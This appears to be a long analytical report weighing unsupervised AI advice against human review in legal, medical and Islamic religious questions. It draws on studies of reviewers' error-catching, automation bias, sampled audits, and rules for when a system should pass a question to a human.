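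Nobody knows p well. Test scores don't measure it, partly because many wrong answers would harm no one. Complaints don't measure it well either. Kadous and colleagues reviewed 1,914 pieces of feedback on Ansari and flagged 28 cases as serious, but people who can't check advice often won't know that it was wrong.

The access argument depends on q, the error rate of people left to guess, which is just as uncertain. Participants in the Oxford medical trial who used their usual sources did at least as well as those who used a chatbot, so for them q was probably no higher than p. If the tenants' chatbot were wrong 35% of the time, as often as their own guesses, unsupervised advice would cost $3,500 and requiring review would cost $2,960. According to Bednarz and colleagues, members of the subcommittee that drafted Colorado's policy thought legal tools would often be better than nothing, though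 they had little evidence on outcomes. If banning a specialised tool sends people to a general chatbot, q is the general chatbot's error rate.

An average error rate doesn't show who receives the wrong answers. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 8% of the million tenants who use it, those 80,000 errors could be scattered, or they could arise because it gives nearly every tenant in one state the wrong deadline. A developer can fix a shared flaw for everyone at once, but only after someone finds it, and no qualified person is reading an unsupervised system's recent answers.

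Any estimate of the harm from unsupervised advice must include harm to people other than the person asking. A husband may accept the risk of a wrong answer for himself, but not on his wife's behalf. Similarly, some respondents in *I had nobody to turn to* worried about giving a chatbot another person's private information without consent.

People don't agree on a dollar value for a void marriage or a sin. Believers may not agree that someone who had no way of learning the law has sinned by breaking it. The eleventh-century jurist al-Juwaynī, in *The erosion of sharia*, imagines islanders who accept God and the prophet but never receive the law and cannot reach a scholar. He holds that they must believe but are not bound by the law's other duties. A believer with a phone is in a very different position, so the islanders' exemption is a poor excuse for guessing about a marriage.

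This comparison partly avoids having to measure how bad a sin is. When the cost of review is tiny compared with the harm, H cancels because it multiplies the errors under both rules, so only the number of errors matters. Unsupervised advice is then the better rule if p is below about 28% with the first case's level of access, or about 1% with the second's. But this treats all errors as equally bad, and people disagree about whether it is worse to wrongly tell a couple that they are still married or that they are divorced.

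Believers without advice also have an alternative to guessing. *Islamic Laws*, a manual by the Shia authority Ali al-Sistani, lets a layperson who doesn't follow a jurist's rulings act with precaution instead, avoiding whatever some jurists forbid and doing whatever some consider obligatory. Someone unsure about eye drops could wait until sunset to use them, if the delay is safe. But precaution would keep the angry husband and his wife from living as a couple, in case they are divorced, and keep her from remarrying, in case they are not. Caution similarly burdened the Jewish women who observed the law too strictly.

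### When unsupervised use is easiest to defend

Rearranging the formula shows when unsupervised advice costs less than requiring review:

(1 − a)(q − p)H + ac > aspH

Unsupervised advice can prevent harm to people who would otherwise guess, and it saves fees and delay for people who would otherwise have had reviewed advice. These benefits must be weighed against the harm from errors that review would have caught.

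The left side is most likely to be larger when people have no realistic human alternative, because *a* is then small. An alternative is realistic only if it arrives in time, at a price the person can pay, from someone they are willing to ask. The value of *p* is lower when the question has a settled answer, which the chatbot is more likely to get right, and when few personal facts are relevant, because the person has less to leave out.

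The fourth condition, that any harm can be reversed, is needed mainly because the comparison has weaknesses. If p turns out to be much higher than anyone thought, or the chatbot has misled thousands of people in the same way, the mistakes can still be put right. Review is also less worthwhile when the possible harm is small. With the invented figures for p, s and c, review costs more than it saves unless an error would do more than $6,250 of harm.

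Al-Nawawi set out two of these conditions in the thirteenth century. In the passage translated as *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* (2019), he considers a layperson who can find only someone who has memorised a book or two of law. If a qualified mufti can be found elsewhere, the layperson must try to reach him. If that is impossible, the less qualified person may pass on a ruling, but only if exactly the same case appears in a trustworthy book. He may not reason from a similar case, even if he sees no difference between the two cases, because he could be mistaken.

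The question about eye drops meets most of the conditions. Each school has an answer, two facts decide it, and the believer can make up the day's fast later. The believer may be able to phone a scholar, but so little is at stake that the call may not be worth the trouble.

The argument for unsupervised advice is stronger for the tenant's filing than for her defence about the heating. The rules on which form to file, and by when, are settled and depend on few facts, and she probably can't get a lawyer within five days. A missed deadline is hard to undo, but without advice she is likely to miss it anyway. Her defence depends on far more facts.

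The husband's question meets none of the conditions if he can consult a mufti. Authorities disagree about the answer, it depends on facts he may not think to mention, and a mistake could lead his wife to remarry or to stay in a marriage that has ended.

The questions best suited to unsupervised advice are also the easiest to cover with a bank of approved answers. When an answer is settled and depends on few facts, scholars or lawyers can check it once and give it to everyone at almost no extra cost, which raises a and lowers c. The case for unsupervised advice is strongest where nobody has built such a bank, or where the bank doesn't cover the question and the person has no one else to ask.

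## Do human reviewers catch AI errors, and which form of review works best?

Human reviewers catch some AI errors but miss many, even when they are experts who know the system can be wrong. In one set of Kenyan clinic records, more than half of an AI tool's harmful suggestions reached the patient's final notes. The invented examples about tenants used a catch rate of 60%, so requiring review may protect people less than those examples suggest. No study seems to have directly compared the main forms of review. The evidence and the arithmetic favour approving answers to routine questions in advance, and keeping individual sign-off for cases where the reviewer can find out something the AI doesn't know.

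### Invented cases in signed filings

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, so invented citations in filings show that sign-off failed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such citations. He says it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

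The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

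Those 800 cases show that a signed filing hasn't necessarily been checked. They don't show how often lawyers miss an invented case, because nobody counts the ones that lawyers catch before filing. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 376 in the third quarter, though recent figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools.

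In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers filed what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a more recent Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer used an AI search tool to revise a brief and left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool. The day after the other side complained that the brief contained invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In Nevada, lawyers for an anti-pornography group also filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases, Masnick reports on the news site Techdirt.

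Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to catch. Hicks works for Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool shows whether a cited case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it carefully, and checking whether a later court overturned it usually requires a paid research service. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case can catch an argument that needlessly concedes a point. Hicks cites new research in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. If fabrications keep declining, a larger share of the remaining errors will need an expensive reviewer.

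### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Medical trials can measure how often reviewers catch AI errors, which court records can't, because the researchers know which AI answers are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

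Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. About 70% of trial participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice in three cases rather than from following bad advice.

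Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced ones' from 79.7% to 19.8%. A real product that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use, but with a more accurate one, reviewers would see errors so rarely that they might stop looking for them.

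Showing reviewers the AI's sources makes them trust it more, whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions. Each doctor first answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from a retrieval system called CORA, judged whether the citations supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

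In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 65%. The outcome depended heavily on the citations:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Kept the right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and a doctor who was already unsure may have been less critical of the citations. Still, a mufti reviewing a draft answer to the angry husband would face the same danger if the draft cited a genuine ruling that didn't fit the facts. The 65% also makes the doctors' performance look better than it was, because it covers only questions they could answer correctly without help.

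Checking an AI system's answer gets harder when the reviewer has to consult several sources. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its answers become harder to verify. A reviewer can confirm a filing deadline in a minute but may need an afternoon to check a disputed point of divorce law. Reviewers would therefore be most tempted to trust the system on questions that are hard to check, which are also where its mistakes do the most harm.

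Warnings about particular answers can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other kinds of language model. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Warnings from other models would work less well on mistakes that most models share.

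### Does adding a human improve on the AI?

Reviewers can also reject good answers. The broadest evidence on the net effect is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone from October 2024. They pooled 106 experiments that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone. But it did worse than the better of humans or AI alone, by a small margin of about 0.23 standard deviations.

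When humans were better than the AI at a task, combining the two improved on the humans' results, but when the AI was better, adding humans made its results worse. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

The meta-analysis has limits. Its experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them involved language models like today's. Most of the tasks asked people to choose among fixed options, such as classifying an image, and human-AI combinations did better in the few tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. An average score can also be a poor measure of safety, because a reviewer who spoils a few harmless answers but stops one fatal prescription lowers the average while preventing the most serious harm.

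Newer medical trials fit the same pattern. In a 2024 trial of 50 American doctors, those who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with an AI opinion than without one, whether they saw it before or after forming their own, but they did not reliably beat the AI working alone.

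These trials gave the doctor and the AI the same written case. A reviewer who has only the AI's information and is less skilled at the task can add little. But in practice, reviewers can often find out more. A mufti can ask the husband what he meant and ask his wife what he said, and a legal aid lawyer can look up the tenant's case on the court's website. So a service that forbids its reviewers to contact the person asking gives up their main advantage over a model.

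### Oversight as an excuse

Weak review can do harm beyond the errors it misses, because officials can justify adopting a flawed system by saying that a human will correct it. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies on human oversight of software that governments use in their decisions. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, such as spotting which recommendations are wrong.

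Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to show that the software suits the decision and give evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public would then get a say before the agency used the software. A fatwa office, for example, would have to test whether its muftis catch planted mistakes before announcing that they check every answer.

One part of Green's argument, that a promise of oversight persuades people to accept systems they would otherwise reject, rests more on reasoning than data because the effect is hard to measure. Some rules do show the gap he describes between ordering a check and making it possible. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 change to one American state's court rules that requires verification that the legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A tenant without a lawyer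 could use a free tool to confirm that a case exists, but she may not be able to tell whether it supports her defence.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the person nearest to an automated system, in this case the reviewer, will take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

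A junior mufti who has to approve an answer every five minutes would be in a similar position. He would get through 96 in an eight-hour day, and his name would be on any wrong ones. Elish's argument doesn't excuse everyone who signs. The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up the six cases, and they defended the fakes after others had questioned them. Courts sometimes take a reviewer's position into account. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented authorities but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, accepted responsibility but said he had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

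### A doctor who approves the AI's draft

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper, reports the most detailed test of sign-off. It describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews a patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent screens each message for medical advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

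Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, with g-AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each conducting one interview. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate panel of doctors judged the results.

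The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, compared with 80% for the early-career doctors. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for those doctors and 63.3% for the nurses and assistants. Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation.

The review step added less. The reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The panel considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half the g-AMIE cases. However, reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. Some of the disagreement may also have been about style, because many edits just shortened g-AMIE's long notes.

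No real patients took part, and the human interviewers had no training in the unusual task of taking a history without giving advice. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can gather facts for an expert, but weak evidence that experts improve the AI's conclusions.

A fatwa office could copy the part of the trial that worked by having software question the husband and then give a mufti the transcript without a draft ruling. In interviews after the trial, Google's reviewers complained that they had no flexible way to contact the patient. A mufti would have the same complaint if the office didn't let him phone the couple.

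### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work, rather than the other way around. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult checks it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means the tool found no concerns, and yellow means there is feedback the officer can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but still makes the decision.

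An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when an officer asked for it, and its results were mixed. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The tool had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the officers' final notes, so the officers had kept out only 42%. In 118 cases, however, the tool's advice fully removed a risk in the officer's original notes.

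The redesigned version did better in its first large study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they weren't feeling better. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues worked for Penda and for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ran the tool.

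A randomised trial then tested whether fewer documented errors meant healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the rest, not a significant difference. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Because treatment failure was so rare, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit, according to Epocrates.

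In the trial, officers also rejected good advice. An expert panel looked at 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 716 cases. The same workforce had let through more than half of the harmful suggestions in 2024, but in 2025 it resisted suggestions that were mostly sound. People in this position have trouble telling an AI's good advice from its bad advice.

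Using AI to check the human is still attractive because a missed or mistaken alert leaves the patient with the care they would have had anyway, as long as the officer doesn't follow bad advice. The model also cost only about four US cents per patient, and the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. A similar tool could alert a mufti that nobody has asked the husband about earlier divorces, or a legal aid volunteer that the tenant's form lacks a signature. No trial seems to have tested this in law or religion.

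### What each form of review costs

Besides using AI as the checker, a service can involve experts in four main ways. Experts can approve a bank of answers, sign off on the AI's answers or audit a sample of them. A board of scholars or professionals can also choose the system's sources, write its rules and order corrections.

| Form of review | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
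| Approved answer bank | Errors in an answer, before anyone receives it | A sound answer given to the wrong person, or one that has gone out of date | Expert time once per answer, plus updates |
| Sign-off | Errors that show in the draft or the facts supplied, including one-off errors | Facts that nobody asked for, and errors that look well supported | Expert time on every question, plus delay |
| Sampled audit | Errors that recur often | Rare errors, and harm done before the audit | Expert time on the sample only |
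| Board | Bad sources and faults that affect many answers | Problems that nobody reports to it | A few experts' time, and real control over the system |

If a service receives 10,000 questions a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the reviews take 833 hours a day, which is eight hours of work without a break for about 104 reviewers. To run all week with reviewers who each work five days, the service would have to employ about 146. Having experts answer from scratch would take more people. At the Emirati fatwa centre, 40 muftis take up to 1,500 calls a day, so 10,000 calls would need at least 267 muftis.

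When questions repeat, an answer bank costs far less than signing off every answer. If two scholars each spent an hour on each of 2,000 stored answers, the work would take 4,000 hours, less than five days of sign-off at the rate above. If the bank handled 80% of questions, signing off answers to the remaining 2,000 questions a day would take about 21 reviewers. The saving depends on the software correctly identifying questions the bank doesn't cover. An error in the bank reaches everyone who asks that question, so a second scholar is worth the money.

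Sampling takes even less reviewer time, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If a share p of all answers is wrong, a random sample of 300 has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of containing no errors, which falls below 5% once p passes about 1%. So if reviewers check 300 answers, which takes 25 hours, and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 answers a day, that could still mean about 100 wrong answers daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 sampled answers with no errors.

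The 1% limit applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. Suppose 2% of users ask about divorce and a third of the answers they get are wrong. A sample of 300 would contain about six divorce questions, and 13% of the time it would include no wrong answers about divorce. Each type of question therefore needs its own sample. For 20 types, reviewers would have to check 6,000 answers, which would take 500 hours, still less than one day of full sign-off.

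The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 60%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. Penda's experience suggests that reviewers can miss a much larger share. Early in 2024, its own quality team audited 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. The later panel of doctors found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of records. At that rate, 100 random cases would contain none only about three times in 10,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tool or the way officers used it may have changed between the two reviews, or the panel may have applied a stricter standard. An audit by outsiders would at least make it easier to test whether the standards differed.

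A board makes the most of each hour of expert time because one decision changes every later answer. It could add a page of instructions like the one that made the Islamic chatbot Ansari firmer under pressure, remove an unreliable book, or require the system to name the school behind each ruling. But it could just as easily spread a mistake or leave out a school that its members dislike. A board that only meets twice a year to discuss principles also won't learn about specific errors, such as the chatbot confusing eye drops with nose drops. The board needs to see audit results and users' complaints, and developers must be required to act on its decisions.

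The forms of review therefore work better together. For a large service, a board could choose the sources, a bank of approved answers could cover common questions, and experts could sign off on answers to the remaining serious ones. Reviewers could then regularly sample answers from every category to check whether the arrangement is working. Among existing services, the scholars who use Singapore's IftaSG make the final ruling, while Garfield.Law and Utah's prescription programme both planned to begin with sign-off and move towards sampling.

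### Making review more than a signature

Whichever form a service chooses, its reviewers need five things:

- Enough time for the kind of check involved. Five minutes is plenty for comparing an answer about eye drops with a stored fatwa, but not for reading the cases cited in a brief.
- Authority to refuse. A reviewer must be able to reject a draft, contact the person asking, or take a whole topic offline without being penalised for slowing things down.
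- The sources, with the relevant passage next to each claim. Because a citation can also mislead, reviewers should write down their own answer to a serious question before they see the system's.
- Planted errors, so that managers know whether reviewers are paying attention.
- A way to recall a wrong answer after it has gone out.

Airport security scanners already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. A fatwa office or legal service could test its reviewers in the same way, by slipping drafts with planted errors into their queue, and stop any they approved from reaching the public. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 45% and 74%. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because reviewers who always spot an invented verse may still approve the right rule applied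 to the wrong facts.

An advice service can warn users about wrong answers it has already given if it records which answers relied on which source and gives users a way to hear about corrections. For example, an auditor might discover on Wednesday that a chatbot has been telling tenants in one county that they have seven days to reply to a summons when they have five. Correcting the chatbot helps only people who ask later, so the service also needs to reach the tenants who asked on Monday while they still have time to file. People who ask anonymously about a marriage may not want to leave a phone number, so the service could give them a code for checking later whether a scholar has changed the answer.

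## Which questions should an AI system pass to a human?

An AI system should pass a question to a human when the human's answer is likely to be enough of an improvement to justify the time and expense of asking. The model's confidence isn't enough to decide this, because leading models often guess when they lack the answer, and a model can have high confidence in a rule but miss the fact that decides the case. A service therefore also needs fixed triggers that send certain questions to a human regardless of the model's confidence.

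### Chow's rule

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) credits C. K. Chow with working out, in 1957, the basic rule for when a machine should decline to classify a pattern. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for declining and how the error rate depends on the share of patterns the machine declines.

If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and rejecting a case (passing it to a human) carries a penalty of c, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. When c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system should then answer whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the penalty for rejecting to vary from case to case.

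Chow's rule puts a price on rejection without asking what happens to the case afterwards. An advice service has to count the human's mistakes too. Again let p be the AI's chance of a harmful error, H the harm and c the cost of asking, and let e be the human's chance of such an error. The system should escalate when:

pH > eH + c

An AI system should pass a question to a human when p > e + c/H, where p is the system's chance of a harmful error, e is the human's, c is the cost of asking the human, and H is the harm from a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs a tenant $10,000, a lawyer makes a harmful error 2% of the time, and asking the lawyer costs $300. The system should then escalate when its chance of error is above 5%. The threshold falls to 2.3% if the harm is $100,000 and rises to 32% if the harm is $1,000. A service that uses 5% for every question will therefore refer too many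 low-stakes questions and too few high-stakes ones.

The formula applies to a single question from a person who can reach a human. Someone who can't would have to guess if the AI didn't answer.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers itself, and risk is how often those answers are wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses both measures. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) writes g(x) = 1 when the system answers question x, so coverage is the probability that g(x) = 1, and risk is the average loss over the questions where g(x) = 1.

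Developers usually give each answer a confidence score and have the system decline to answer when the score is below a cut-off. The table uses invented numbers to show how raising the cut-off affects the outcomes for 1,000 questions.

| Coverage | Questions the AI answers | Wrong answers among them | Questions for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 |
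| 50% | 500 | 10 (2%) | 500 |
| 20% | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 |

The AI would have got 40% of the first 200 referred questions wrong, so a human is well worth the cost for those. Its error rate would have been 10% on the next 300 and under 3% on the last 300. The tenant's threshold is 5%, so this service should stop referring questions at about 50% coverage.

Real systems get a curve this good only if the confidence score ranks their answers well. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small open models, including Qwen-7B. To keep its error rate at 10% on a set of science exam questions, Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9% of them when its score was based on the probabilities it gave its answers. It could answer 46.3% when it first checked its own answers.

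The same check helped much less on questions about common misconceptions. At 80% coverage, it cut the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a different simple score cut it to 37.5%. So a fatwa office would have to test a cut-off on the kinds of questions it receives before relying on it.

Developers can also train a model to rank its answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) did this, and in a simulated medical task its method was the only one tested that met the target accuracy while still answering a reasonable share of the questions. But the paper warns that under a strict error limit the model could answer only a very small share, and serious religious and legal questions need strict limits.

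### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a technique for choosing which questions to pass to a human, based on both the model's confidence and an estimate of where the human tends to be wrong. A cut-off on the model's confidence alone ignores who will receive the question. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with framing learning to defer in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag with treating the model and the software that routes questions as one problem in 2020. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking the human has no downside, the system should pass on a question when the human is more likely than the model to be right.

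Suppose a chatbot is 75% likely to be right about a point of Maliki inheritance law, while the mufti on duty, who trained in Hanafi law, is 65% likely to be right. If the system refers every question on which its confidence is below 80%, it sends him this one and the answer is less likely to be right. A system that has learned to defer, by comparing its own accuracy with the human's, would answer the question itself or, better, send it to a Maliki mufti.

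*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the router, which decides whether the human or the model answers, makes the best choices only if its estimates are fine enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the model is. The estimates must be finer when the human has more expertise, and this requirement becomes impossible to meet in general when the human uses information that the router can't see.

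Religious advice often falls into that last category. Two husbands might type the same account of a quarrel, but a mufti's questions would reveal that only one of them had already divorced his wife twice. Because the messages are identical, the software must send either both men to the mufti or neither.

Sometimes the system needs only a fact from the human and can do the rest itself. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) works through an example in which the machine has one piece of information and the expert has another. Handing the case over uses only the expert's piece, but the best predictor using both pieces would be more accurate than the machine or the expert alone. Similarly, a court clerk can confirm in a minute that a landlord has filed a case, and the tenant's chatbot can then work out her deadline.

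### Why confidence is not enough

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law and health. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Of the questions a model did not get right, the company calculates the share that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The company calls this share the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" would be more accurate.

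In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported guessing rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, September 2026), then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

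A guessing rate covers only the questions that a model didn't get right, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers a user would receive. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports each model's accuracy and a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. These figures allow an estimate of how often three models answer wrongly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or none |
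|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 12% | About 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | About 5% | About 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | About 2% | About 50% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the most knowledgeable model tested, but it gives about six times as many wrong answers as Argon. Argon is more cautious and leaves about half the questions without a full answer. The questions are hard and test what a model can recall, so these results don't predict how often a chatbot with a good legal library would get a filing date wrong. But they show that a service can't assume a more knowledgeable model will also be better at declining to answer when it should. A model's caution can also change with the language of the question, as it did on Islamic law.

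Even a model that never guessed at a rule could be wrong about the facts. Suppose a chatbot is rightly 95% sure that a divorce spoken in blind rage is invalid, and there is a 60% chance that the husband was that angry. The chance that the answer gets both the rule and the facts right is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. A confidence score that covers only the rule would still be 95%, high enough to clear almost any cut-off for answering without human review.

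*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. A fatwa office could likewise set a much stricter threshold for divorce than for fasting. But if the model can't detect which facts are missing, no threshold will reliably identify the cases it gets wrong.

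### Triggers that don't depend on confidence

A trigger is a condition that requires the system to pass a question to a human even when the model's confidence in its answer is high. Some triggers also require the system to do something useful first.

| Trigger | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing personal facts | The husband hasn't said whether he divorced his wife before | Ask him, and refer him if he can't or won't say |
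| Another person's rights | His wife's marriage depends on the answer | Refer him to someone who can also hear from her |
| An act that is hard to undo | A worker is about to sign away a legal claim | Suggest waiting if that is safe, and refer before the worker signs |
| A deadline | The tenant's answer is due on Monday | Give her the form and date now, and refer her to someone who can reply in time |
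| No settled ruling | A couple asks about a fertility treatment that their scholars haven't ruled on | Refer, without extending an older ruling |
| Real disagreement between schools | A husband and wife follow different schools | Set out the positions, and refer if the couple can't tell which applies |
| Distress or danger | A woman asks if she may leave a husband who hits her | Give emergency contacts first, then refer her to someone trained to help |
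| Rephrasing until the answer suits | The husband's anger grows with every message | Stop issuing new answers, and refer him with every version he gave |

Two of these triggers match the distinction in *Classification with Reject Option* between ambiguous cases, where more than one label could be right, and unfamiliar ones, where the machine had little or no training data. Disagreement between schools makes a question ambiguous, and a new medical technique makes it unfamiliar. A confidence score may miss both, because a model can fluently give one school's view or extend an old ruling to a new treatment with no sign of doubt.

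The software can also fail to notice that a trigger applies. Developers can make this less likely by using mechanical triggers where possible. Doctronic's prescription system does this when it compares the dose on the bottle with the dose in the pharmacy record. A fatwa service could send a mufti every question about whether a particular divorce counts, instead of relying on the model to judge how hard the case is. A rule like that would send the mufti some easy cases, but reviewers can test it in an afternoon, and users would find it harder to argue their way around it.

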